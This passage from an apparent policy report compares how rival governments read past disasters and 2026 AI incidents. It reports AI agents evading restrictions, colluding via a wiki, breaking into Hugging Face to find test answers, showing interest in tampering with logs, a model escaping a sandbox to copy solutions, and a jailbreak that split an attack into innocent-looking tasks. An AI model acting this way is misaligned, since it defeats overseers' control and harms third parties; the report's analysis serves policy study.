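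Washington publicly demanded an explanation in March 1980, while the treaty's members were meeting in Geneva to review it. Moscow repeated the story about meat. The Reagan administration later told Congress that the Soviet Union was violating the treaty. Some American scientists were less sure. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, for example, found the meat story plausible after talking to Soviet doctors.

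In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson's team went to the city that year and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running downwind from the laboratory. The team's findings, published in *Science* in 1994, supported what American officials had said from the beginning.

Washington took the accident as proof of hostile preparations, a conclusion that does not fully match any of the three readings. The Americans did not think Moscow had attacked anyone, and they cared much less about how the spores had escaped than about why the laboratory had them. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, so American officials had no similar factory of their own to worry about.

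A government can usually limit the damage by admitting an accident, but Moscow could not offer that reassurance without confirming that it had breached the treaty. Its lie delayed agreement on the cause for thirteen years. Secrecy has had a similar effect in some nuclear accidents and in disputes over where epidemics began.

The treaty's members took a modest step in 1986, partly because of the suspicion that Sverdlovsk had created. They agreed to tell one another about unusual outbreaks of disease and about their high-security laboratories. This gave governments a way to check on each other without agreeing about what had happened in 1979.

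An accident in a classified AI project would create the same difficulty, because the government responsible could not release the system's logs without revealing what it had been building. Even if its rival believed the harm was unintended, the rival would want to know what the system was for.

### The 737 MAX: grounding a rival's aircraft before the rival did

On 29 October 2018, a new Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157, including eight Chinese citizens. In both cases, a faulty sensor reading led the aircraft's flight-control software, MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it.

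The day after the Ethiopian crash, China's aviation regulator ordered the country's airlines to stop flying the model, of which they had 96. It said the two accidents had some similarities, since both aircraft had been recently delivered and had crashed soon after take-off. On 12 March the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, said its review had found no systemic problem and no reason to ground the aircraft. It reversed its position the next day, after new satellite data and evidence from the wreckage showed similarities between the two flights.

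China had not grounded the aircraft after the Indonesian crash, which could have been one airline's bad luck. The second crash involved a different airline in another part of the world, so the aircraft was the obvious common factor. Here a regulator applied Kelley's reasoning. This suggests that a foreign ministry might do nothing after a first AI accident but act within a day of a similar second one.

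Some suspected that the grounding was a move in the trade war between the two countries, or a favour to COMAC, the Chinese state company developing a competing airliner. Politics cannot explain much of the order, because Britain, the European Union and Australia also grounded the aircraft before the United States did. It may explain more of the delay in returning the aircraft to service. American regulators cleared the modified aircraft in November 2020 and European regulators in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

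China thus read the crashes as a danger to its own people and accepted having aircraft sit idle to protect them. But the danger came from one foreign product, so Beijing could protect Chinese passengers without asking whether a Chinese company might make a similar mistake. The order required nothing of Chinese manufacturers. The equivalent after an AI accident would be for China to ban one American agent while Chinese agents kept working in the same power stations.

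### CrowdStrike: an outage that other countries could watch

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update to its security software. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks in many countries. China and Russia were almost unaffected. Few Chinese organisations bought from CrowdStrike, which had often accused Beijing of hacking, and sanctions had cut Russia off from many Western suppliers.

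Russia's digital ministry said the outage showed once again why the country should replace foreign software, above all in critical infrastructure. Chinese state media reported that the country's airlines and banks were working normally, and commentators credited Chinese-made software. Officials and companies in both countries had long promoted domestic products, and the outage helped them make their case. The outage was easily accepted as a rival's lapse because computers in Moscow and Beijing kept working.

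An engineer might instead have blamed the program's design. CrowdStrike's program needed deep access to the operating system and received updates automatically, so one mistake could disable every customer at once. Chinese and Russian security programs with the same design could fail similarly. Replacing an American product with a domestic one changes which company can cause an outage, and it may make the next outage worse at home if the whole country relies on a single domestic supplier.

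### Why similar causes produced different readings

In the six cases, the kind of disaster was not enough to determine how a rival would read it. Among the deliberate attacks alone, rivals reached all three readings.

| Case | Whose tool or product | Did the government judging it use the same thing? | Secret programme involved? | Reading that won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September | American airliners | Yes, Russia and China had similar aircraft and airports | No | Shared danger |
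| Crocus City Hall | Ordinary guns and fire | Not relevant | No | Hostile act, in Russia |
| WannaCry | American hacking tool, aimed at Windows | Yes, Russia ran Windows | Yes, the NSA's | Rival's lapse, in Russia, with a call for talks |
| Sverdlovsk | Soviet military laboratory | No | Yes, the Soviet one | Proof of a banned programme, in the United States |
| 737 MAX | American airliner | Yes, Chinese airlines flew 96 | No | Danger to China from one product |
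| CrowdStrike | American security software | Hardly at all | No | Rival's lapse, in China and Russia |

Rivals care about the tool used in an attack mainly when it implicates someone in particular. The hijackers of 2001 used American aircraft and had trained at American flying schools, but airliners are used worldwide, and Russian and Chinese officials saw no reason to blame the manufacturer. One agency had made EternalBlue in secret, so attention turned to its origin. A widely available open-weight model is closer to the airliner, and a model stolen from a laboratory's servers is closer to EternalBlue. The comparison is imperfect, because officials would still know which company had published the open-weight model.

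A government's reaction to a foreign accident depends a great deal on whether its own country uses the product. In March 2019 China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, which its citizens were boarding every day. It did not run CrowdStrike's faulty software, and it used that outage to praise its own industry. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so Beijing could respond to most accidents with American agents as it did to the CrowdStrike outage. American companies do use Chinese open-weight models, and a disaster caused by one of those would put Washington closer to China's position in March 2019.

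However, rivals that use the same product do not always see an attack on it as a shared danger. Russia used the Windows software that WannaCry attacked, but Putin spoke mainly about the Americans, whose secret hacking tool the attack had used, and less about the flaw in Windows.

Secrecy made governments less likely to explain what had happened and other countries more likely to suspect them. The NSA could not discuss EternalBlue freely, and the Soviet government could not discuss its Sverdlovsk laboratory at all, so other countries had to guess what else was hidden. Boeing's crashes left wreckage, flight recorders and satellite tracks that several countries could examine, and regulators in rival countries agreed on the basic facts within days. If AI companies kept usable logs and let outsiders read them, an AI accident could resemble the Boeing crashes more than Sverdlovsk.

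In the Crocus case, relations between the governments seem to have mattered more than any of these features. The guns and the gunmen could be explained without a state sponsor, but Moscow suspected Ukraine because the two were at war. It also made the American warning part of its accusation, when the warning should have counted as proof of good faith.

These six cases were selected, and people remember them partly because the reactions were dramatic. They show what can happen, but not how often. Crocus, for example, is enough to show that terrorism does not always unite rivals. The United States was also involved in all six, as the victim, the maker of the product, the owner of the leaked tool, the accuser or, in the Crocus case, one of the accused. Other rivals may react to each other differently.

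None of the six cases involved a machine that seemed to have goals of its own. MCAS comes closest because it repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down against the pilots' efforts, but Boeing's engineers had designed it to do that whenever the sensor reported a dangerous angle. WannaCry copied itself between computers without further orders, but nobody supposed that it wanted anything. Officials argued about which people were responsible, but they could always name some, such as terrorists, spies, laboratory staff or managers. After a misalignment disaster, they would first have to accept that a machine had chosen a course that no person wanted, which none of these cases required.

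## How governments read the 2026 cases of AI agents acting on their own

By the summer of 2026, officials had real cases of AI agents taking actions that nobody had chosen for them. Governments commented on these incidents, but nobody died in them and the damage was slight compared with a city losing power in January, so they are only weak evidence of how governments would react to mass deaths. American models caused the two best-known incidents, which made Beijing the onlooker, a role no player took in the crisis exercises. In August a Chinese model also left its test environment, and Washington became the onlooker.

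### Two incidents and how they came to light

The earlier incident was on DSEwiki, a German website for programmers that anyone can edit. In May and June 2026, OpenAI agents working on test tasks used it as a message board. They left about 18,000 messages, swapping answers and tips for getting round their restrictions, according to Khaleej Times' *Thousands of OpenAI agents took over German website, researchers say* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP.

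Outside researchers made this public on 4 September. One of them, Sydney Von Arx, wrote that she and her co-authors believed OpenAI had known and failed to disclose it. OpenAI replied that it could not respond at once because the researchers had refused to show it their findings beforehand, and that it had mentioned such incidents in a recent report. Outlook Business, citing Reuters, says OpenAI officials had learned of the takeover weeks earlier. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that the company kept quiet for weeks.

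The July breach of Hugging Face is better documented. OpenAI had set about 1,200 agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of attacking flawed software. Some of its problems may be impossible to solve. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI reported that its models had concluded this themselves and that this seems to have led them to cheat. They broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, independent investigators found that no agent alerted a human and that at least a fifth showed an interest in tampering with the record of what they had done. This interest in concealment points to misalignment rather than malfunction.

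According to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), the agents entered Hugging Face's servers on 9 July. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July, and OpenAI claimed responsibility on 21 July. On 26 August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their independent investigation, and OpenAI published its own technical report. Both came with Chinese translations.

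The explanation was unusually easy for a rival government to believe. The company that built the agents said they were to blame, outsiders confirmed it, and Chinese officials never had to rely on the US government's word. The victims were an American company and a German website, so nobody in Beijing had reason to suspect an attack on China. If Chinese officials had still dismissed the breach as an American problem, they would be very unlikely to see a shared danger after a disputed blackout.

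### The Chinese model that came to the rescue

Chinese state media first presented the breach as a story about a Chinese model coming to Hugging Face's rescue. Hugging Face had tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, but their safety filters blocked the material because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers.

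*Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026) appeared on 23 July in Global Times, a Communist Party-controlled newspaper. In it, Chen Jing, vice president of a technology research institute, said the episode exposed structural flaws in America's closed approach to AI. ChinaTalk found that Xinhua, the state news agency, wrote that the Chinese model had "saved the day", and that state-run accounts promoted the hashtag "OpenAI lost control of its model".

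GLM-5.2 played a smaller part in the defence than this suggests. Yacine Jernite, head of machine learning at Hugging Face, said the model had helped his company contain the attack very quickly. But the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who read both August reports closely, saw no evidence that open models had provided significant defence during the attack, and ChinaTalk concludes that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 mostly to investigate afterwards. *Who's watching the machines?* (2026), a 3 August article in the state magazine Beijing Review, claimed that Chinese security technology had "ultimately neutralized" the incident, which goes well beyond the evidence.

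This resembles the Chinese response to the CrowdStrike outage, when commentators also used an American failure to praise domestic software. But the same articles also contain the argument that the danger is shared. Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University, told Global Times that the two countries could work together on monitoring risks and responding to incidents. Beijing Review wrote that no country or company could build an effective defence alone and that the industry had to put security first. It then added an American military strike in Venezuela and the European Union's exemption for military AI to its list of concerns, presenting Western governments as part of the problem.

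Chinese outlets were not necessarily told to take this line. As ChinaTalk points out, they know that nationalism sells. The line also had commercial and diplomatic benefits, since Washington was then considering a ban on Chinese models.

Some people in the Chinese industry resisted the boasting that domestic models had beaten American ones. Zhou Hongyi, co-founder of the cybersecurity company Qihoo 360, said in July that this was not the main lesson. He argued that companies need hard limits on what an agent may reach and a way to cut it off at the first sign of trouble, because an agent can fail ten thousand times and keep trying. He also wanted official disclosures to separate confirmed fact from speculation, because anyone can now use AI to produce an impressive but false technical analysis. Zhou's company sells security products, so he gains when customers are worried, but his advice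 assumes that an agent inside a Chinese company could behave as OpenAI's did.

### Ministries, regulators and an attack on Anthropic

*Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of China's science ministry, published a long account of the breach on 29 August. ChinaTalk describes its tone as strong but neutral and technical. The article drew on the independent investigation and OpenAI's report, and noted that no human had told the agents to attack. It asked how anyone could detect such behaviour in time or stop agents from amplifying each other's risks, but proposed no policy.

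In a separate article, the newspaper interviewed Huang Wenhong, from a research institute attached to the industry ministry. He recommended treating every agent as a potential insider threat and using AI to watch for attacks at machine speed. His advice applies to agents built on any country's models, including Chinese ones.

At a press conference on 1 September, Wang Lihong, a deputy bureau head at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, listed five security challenges that AI creates. Global Times reported Wang as saying that recent incidents at several technology companies had highlighted the risk of advanced models losing control. The last challenge was "technological hegemony", by which Wang meant countries blocking supply chains with export controls and publishing misleading test reports to discredit other countries' models. Wang treated loss of control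 as a problem shared by all countries, but hinted that foreign reports about Chinese models might be meant to discredit them.

The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, discussed the German wiki in a WeChat article on 17 September. According to Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026), the ministry thought that one agent crossing a line might still be controllable, but that a group of agents teaching one another to cross it breached AI's safety boundaries. It described how the agents had warned each other and moved elsewhere when the site's administrators deleted their pages. It told readers to be careful about what they authorise agents to do, to stop any agent that acts without permission, and to keep the records.

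The ministry also complained that the company had identified the activity within weeks but issued no specific public warning, and that similar activity had then appeared on another foreign platform within months. This treats the incident as a rival's lapse, but the complaint is reasonable. If OpenAI had published what it knew in June, Hugging Face and other firms would at least have known what to look for in July. Complaining about late disclosure also implies that the government would use an early warning, which is what the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on a week later is meant to provide.

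Four days before the WeChat article, the ministry's head, Chen Yixin, had written about American AI quite differently. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, summarises his article of 13 September. Chen warned that models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger the networks on which China depends. He was presumably thinking of someone using the models against China, and he wanted stronger Chinese defences.

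The most hostile piece was about a company rather than either incident. On 30 August, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary channel under the state broadcaster CCTV, argued that Anthropic had become a tool of Washington's AI arms race. It said technology leaders who believe their safety standards are the world's standards suffered from an "American disease". It accused Anthropic of presenting commercial competition as a safety issue, for example by treating users in different regions differently. But the commentary also asked for a scientific definition of a genuine safety threat that both sides could accept, which left some room for agreement.

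The commentary uses the Chinese word *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security. Sinocism, another newsletter on China, translated it as "security" in this passage, while ChinaTalk argued for "safety" because the writers were contesting Western ideas of AI safety. American officials who read "security" may mistake a Chinese worry about uncontrolled machines for a worry about the United States, and those who read "safety" may make the opposite mistake.

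On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to slow AI development because they might lose control of the technology, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Two days later, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to these American calls by saying that spreading narratives about threats, confrontation and unfair competition could only obstruct the global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's Russian-language report *Распространение нарративов об угрозах со стороны искусственного интеллекта* (2026).

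| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Subject | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Global Times | Chinese model's part after the Hugging Face breach | Rival's lapse, with calls for cooperation |
| 3 August | Beijing Review | Hugging Face breach | Shared danger, with China taking credit |
| 29 August | *Science and Technology Daily* | Hugging Face breach | Shared danger |
| 30 August | Yuyuan Tantian | Anthropic and American AI politics | Rival's lapse, rooted in ideology |
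| 1 September | Wang Lihong, CAC | AI security risks in general | Shared danger, beside a complaint about "hegemony" |
| 13 September | Chen Yixin, state security minister | American models' cyber abilities | Threat from the rival's tools |
| 14 September | Guo Jiakun, Foreign Ministry | American calls to slow down | None; distrust of the warning |
| 17 September | Ministry of State Security | German wiki | Shared danger, made worse by late disclosure |

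Beijing's tone depended on the subject. When Chinese writers discussed what the agents had done, they mostly described a danger of the technology. They criticized the United States when the subject was an American company, American restrictions on Chinese models or an American request. The article of 23 July fits this pattern because it was mainly about Washington's treatment of Chinese models. Nobody listed in the table called either incident a covert American operation.

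Departmental interests explain part of this, as Jervis's work would suggest. State media promoted domestic models, and Chen Yixin wrote about an outside threat. But his ministry could have accused OpenAI or Washington of something worse than slowness over the German wiki. Instead, most of its article described how groups of agents behave.

None of these speakers, however, announced an inspection of Chinese developers or a new limit on them in response to either incident. In May, before either incident became public, China's cyberspace regulator had issued guidelines on AI agents that named "operational loss of control" as a risk. Chinese officials were therefore already aware of the risk, much as Putin was already aware of Afghan training camps before September 2001. The incidents gave them an example of it, but it is hard to say how many minds the incidents changed.

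### A real danger that seems to belong to someone else

Officials in Beijing can accept every fact about the Hugging Face breach and still think it does not apply to China yet. Eric Xu, rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, came close to saying so. Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke, citing Reuters, reports in The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Xu wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the "type of risk" that American companies were debating. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could feel the risks too, but he acknowledged a need for balance.

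Xu treats the danger as a feature of very capable models rather than a result of American carelessness, and his answer is to build more capable ones. This would be perverse as policy advice, but it is quite plausible as a description of how people learn. It means that a warning from the leading country may fail simply because of where it comes from.

Once an incident is well documented, further proof from the United States adds almost nothing to a Chinese official's estimate of the danger at home. Suppose that, after OpenAI's admission and the independent investigation, an official in Beijing is 95% sure that the agents acted on their own. If the official sees one chance in five that Chinese models would do the same, the chance that this danger exists in China is 0.95 × 0.20, or 19%. Perfect evidence about the Hugging Face incident could raise that only to 20%. A case at home that persuaded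 the official that the chance was one in two would raise it to about 48%.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, has argued that Beijing will do little of substance about AI safety until it sees the issue as a domestic problem. ChinaTalk reports that he compares this with Chinese climate policy a decade ago. Smog in Chinese cities gave the government its own reason to burn less coal, whatever it thought of foreign arguments about the climate. ChinaTalk itself judges that Beijing expects AI-driven cyber threats to reach China eventually but doesn't feel much urgency.

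Chan and Xu identify different obstacles. Xu thinks Chinese models have to become more powerful, while Chan thinks the danger has to become a domestic political problem. A weaker model could satisfy Chan's condition if it did enough harm in China. That condition seems more likely to be met soon, since Thorbecke reports that China has nearly 1,000 large language models and that its industry has been putting considerably more resources into agents.

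Chinese suspicion of American motives is a further obstacle. According to Thorbecke, Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and sees the calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. Anthropic, whose chief executive called for a slowdown, has also accused Chinese companies of copying its models, and its public policy executive Sarah Heck said on X that such theft created serious national security risks for the United States. A Chinese official can reasonably wonder whether the company cares more about slowing AI development or keeping Chinese companies out.

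Some Westerners make a similar accusation. Chatham House mentions a few cynics who accused OpenAI of disclosing the breach to advertise how powerful its technology is. The American AI critic Gary Marcus accepted the agents had done troubling things, but thought talk of agent "civilisations" risked turning "an avoidable security and governance failure" into theatre. Officials in Beijing who want to call the breach an ordinary lapse can quote Americans, as Putin quoted Microsoft after WannaCry.

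Some evidence counts against this suspicion, though. A company that wanted only publicity would hardly have left the German wiki for outside researchers to expose. *Science and Technology Daily* drew on OpenAI's own report but also on findings from METR and Redwood, which had less to gain from flattering the company.

### When the model was Chinese

In early August, the American cybersecurity start-up Frontier Security said that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had got out of a *sandbox*, a closed computer environment for testing. During a test of its skill at defensive tasks, the model found that it could reach the internet, copied the test's published solutions from GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and used them. It did not attack anyone. Frontier's researchers called this "specification gaming", which means pursuing the measured goal instead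 of doing the task as the testers intended (Ticong, 2026, *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*).

Accounts differ on whose test it was. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, places the test in the UK. The Reuters report of mid-September says K3 bypassed "a British AI Security Institute testing sandbox", which readers could easily take to mean that the institute ran the test. Insurance Journal (2026), carrying a Bloomberg report, says clearly that Frontier ran it without the institute's involvement, using software the institute gives away. Ticong's account agrees. The network settings had left a way out, and the two organisations blamed each other for this.

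The mistake matters because it changes who appears to be making the accusation. A private American company's report that a Chinese model cheated in the company's own test is weak evidence, especially when the test was badly sealed. The same finding from a British government institute would be an official judgement by an American ally.

In its recorded comment, the institute defended its software. A spokesperson called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users were responsible for configuring the tool. The institute didn't say whether K3 had behaved dangerously.

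American officials' best-known statements about K3 came before the escape and concerned other matters. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology official, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, which means training K3 on Fable's output. He also said that Moonshot had acquired powerful Nvidia chips and used them in Thailand, according to AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, a Reuters report. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions and said that "open source is not open season on American IP", according to Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*. Some industry experts doubted that Moonshot could have relied mainly on Fable, given how little time had passed between the two releases. The Chinese embassy called the accusations "entirely unfounded".

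In Stone's terms, Kratsios told an intentional story, with a thief and a punishment. He spoke one day after OpenAI admitted that its own models had broken into another company.

A joint technical assessment by the British institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published on 23 July (CAISI, 2026), came closer to addressing safety. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations when testers asked it to.

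That is a warning about misuse, because the testers directed the attacks. CAISI updated the assessment on 12 August, several days after the sandbox story broke, but the new version still covers only ability and safeguards. In the press reports of the escape, only Frontier's researchers say that K3 lacks restraint. No American official in those reports treats the episode as a sign that American models might do the same, although three American companies had by then reported worse incidents.

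Frontier argued that the Chinese case was more worrying because anyone can download K3, while the American models were unreleased or had lowered safeguards for testing. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) explains Frontier's reasoning that a model that takes a forbidden shortcut so readily would suit a malicious user. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* reports that the episode has led to debate about whether to regulate open-weight models more tightly.

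Chinese commentators blamed closed American models for refusing to help Hugging Face, while American critics of K3 blamed Chinese openness. Both points have some merit, and each supports the remedy its proponents already favoured. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) warned American policymakers against judging models good or bad by their country of origin. He noted that a ban on Chinese models would have deprived Hugging Face of the model that worked.

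K3's behaviour bears on Xu's theory that Chinese AI is too far behind for the risk to be felt. CAISI found that K3 was much weaker at hacking than the best American models, which supports Xu's view that Chinese AI is behind. But a model doesn't need to be the best hacker to look up unprotected answers. Chatham House reported that in the week of OpenAI's disclosure, the British institute published research showing that every model it tested would sometimes cheat to reach an objective. Models seem to become inclined to cheat before they are able to do great damage by cheating.

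It is difficult to get anyone in Beijing to accept a report like Frontier's. Wang Lihong complained about misleading foreign test reports without naming any, but the complaint would easily apply to this one and to CAISI's. Moonshot did not immediately comment on the escape. Chinese officials would give more weight to a Chinese laboratory's own findings. Thorbecke mentions one example, a DeepSeek paper co-authored by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, which warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy".

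### How an ally treated American models

For comparison, Britain's AI Security Institute had trouble with American models in its own tests that summer, including an attack by Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a real person's software project. The institute wrote that it had never before seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting, but it didn't accuse the developer of negligence or the US government of anything.

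The institute also tried to limit alarm. It stressed that no model had escaped, because the testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and that developers' safety filters had been off. It saw no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, criticised the testers more bluntly, telling Scientific American that the year's incidents had different causes but shared one failure, that nobody was monitoring the tests.

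An ally could therefore treat an American model's behaviour as a shared danger and publish that reading, with evidence, within weeks. The British institute had the transcripts, could question the model again and had worked with its developer before. It also had reasons to be gentle, because it depends on American companies for access to their models and its own choices had helped cause the incident. Trust between governments and access to the facts both made the British reading easier. A Chinese institute with the same transcripts might have written something similar, but nobody has tried this.

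### Whether misalignment persuades best

The events of 2026 partly support the idea that a misalignment disaster would be the most persuasive kind. The best comparison comes from the Ministry of State Security. In the same week, it treated agents that acted on their own as a general danger, while its minister treated American models with strong cyber abilities as a threat to Chinese infrastructure. The absence of human direction seems to have reduced the hostility somewhat. But one ministry and two articles are weak evidence, and the articles differed in subject and probably in purpose.

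China's security ministry and the science ministry's newspaper both readily accepted that agents had done things no human ordered. Independent investigators had made this easier to accept, as had a Chinese policy tradition that already included loss of control. This evidence suggests that the theories of blame were too pessimistic in predicting that officials would find misalignment the hardest cause to believe.

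The prediction that misalignment would be damaging to admit has held up better. Chinese officials acknowledged the risk with almost no harm to themselves, because the companies at fault were American. None of the statements in the table names a Chinese model that slipped out of control. Washington avoided the damage too. It discussed K3 as stolen property and a possible weapon, and the Trump administration continued to oppose AI regulation at home after American agents had broken into real companies.

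The order of events is mixed evidence that good evidence softened Beijing's tone. The two boastful articles in the table date from 23 July and 3 August, and the sober technical accounts came after the reports of 26 August. But the attack on Anthropic appeared four days after those reports, and Guo's rebuff two weeks later. Xi and Trump were also due to meet in late September, which gave Chinese officials a reason to sound responsible about AI whatever they had learned from METR.

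## How governments have read AI misuse and ordinary AI faults

No human ordered the agents to break into Hugging Face, so neither government had to accuse the other of it. Misuse is always carried out by people, and in the best-documented case of large-scale AI misuse so far, those people allegedly worked for one of the two rivals.

### When the suspect is the rival government

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its AI programming tool. On 13 November it announced that a group had used the tool to attack about thirty technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had got into a few of them. The company believed "with high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

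Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the attack worked. The operators chose the targets and built software that could run Claude with little supervision. Claude would normally refuse such work, so they *jailbroke* it (tricked it past its safeguards) by cutting the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks and telling Claude that it worked for a security firm testing defences. Claude then mapped the targets' systems, wrote code to exploit their flaws, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value.

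Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. Claude also made mistakes, sometimes inventing passwords or presenting public information as secret.

China's foreign ministry replied the next day, when a Bloomberg reporter raised the accusation at a press briefing. Its spokesman, Lin Jian, said he was not familiar with the details, called the accusations groundless and rejected "vilification and smears under the pretext of cybersecurity". The exchange comes at the end of the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025).

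Lin's denial is no evidence either way, because Beijing would have denied the accusation whether or not it was true. Anthropic's accusation is better evidence, but it has gaps. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a New York Times report, notes that the company did not name the targets or explain how it had identified the hackers. An official in Beijing with no knowledge of the operation could reasonably have asked for more evidence.

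In its account, Anthropic also warned that the case probably reflected how leading AI models in general behave, and that many more attackers would use the same techniques. If so, criminals could do the same to a Chinese bank. The reporter had asked Lin only about the accusation, and Lin did not address this wider warning.

If he had wanted to discuss the warning, he would have had trouble separating it from the accusation. A government accused of the misuse can't easily cite the case as proof of a common danger, because that would mean accepting an account that blames it. The Soviet government had a similar problem over Sverdlovsk.

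The two sides were already on bad terms. On 5 September 2025, shortly before it noticed the campaign, Anthropic had extended its ban on Chinese customers to their foreign subsidiaries, citing national security. 張's *AI巨擘Anthropic擴大禁止中國使用*, in Taiwan's Liberty Times, reports that China's foreign ministry objected to governments and firms using technology and trade as political weapons. Microsoft and OpenAI had also accused Chinese state groups of misusing AI that year. Lin's answer in November was by then Beijing's standard one.

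### The same kind of model, seen from Beijing

Ten months later, on 13 September 2026, the magazine of China's internet regulator published a warning about American models from State Security Minister Chen Yixin. He called Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, because they can find flaws quickly and link them into a complete attack.

Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen did not claim anyone had used either model against China. Chen also avoided the subject of China's own hacking. His article was therefore a judgement about what the United States could do, not about an actual incident.

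Cyberattacks were one of six risks on Chen's list. His first concern was the Communist Party's hold on power, which he thought "hostile forces" could weaken with cheap, mass-produced rumours. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, told the New York Times that officials fear, for example, a fake video of Xi making an announcement he never made. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) carries the report in Spanish. The other risks on Chen's list were espionage and data leaks, American technology controls and monopolies, the use of algorithms in governing society, and military AI.

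Loss of control is not a separate item on that list, although Chen's ministry wrote about escaped agents four days later. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) contrasts his article with the American calls for a slowdown that weekend, and concludes that he saw the risks mainly in terms of political control, foreign threats and strategic rivalry.

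American officials would agree with much of what Chen wrote about Mythos. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had warned that the strongest models could change cyberattack and defence within months. The two sides largely agree about what the models can do but disagree about whose use of them is dangerous. An accusation of state espionage makes that disagreement worse, though a terrorist attack might settle it for a while.

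Chinese writers had been discussing Mythos since Anthropic announced it in April. 马's *全球紧张“AI挖漏洞”,中国提供新方案*, a Global Times article, described its ability to find flaws as a double-edged sword and China as one of the countries that suffer most from cyberattacks. 中国电子报 (2026), an electronics industry newspaper, predicted the pressure would speed up the development of Chinese security products and benefit the leading domestic firms. In June, Li Yan, an official at a Beijing research institute linked to the security ministry, wrote in *AI’s Mythos Moment Arrives* that the breakthrough might intensify geopolitical competition (Li 2026).

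Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, told the New York Times that Beijing was approaching its AI talks with Washington as a rival, not as a partner in a shared humanitarian mission. He thought Chen's article drew a red line before the talks, since China would never trade its political security for an international safety agreement.

Gao is probably right about the ministry's motives, but the article, translated by Cowhig (2026), also includes a passage on the well-being of all humanity. Chen also called AI an "international public good". Less than two weeks later, the two governments agreed to set up their incident channel. Officials can evidently see a rival's models as a threat and still want a way to talk about them.

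### A recall aimed at foreigners

The US government had by then taken a much more drastic step over Anthropic's models. On 9 June 2026 the company released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos models for the general public. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

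In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government's letter did not explain the security concern, but that the company understood officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read some software and fix its flaws. It had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which other companies' public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to other models would stop nearly all new releases.

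Accounts differ on who found the problem. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, reported that officials had found ways around the safeguards. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reported that Amazon and other companies had warned the department.

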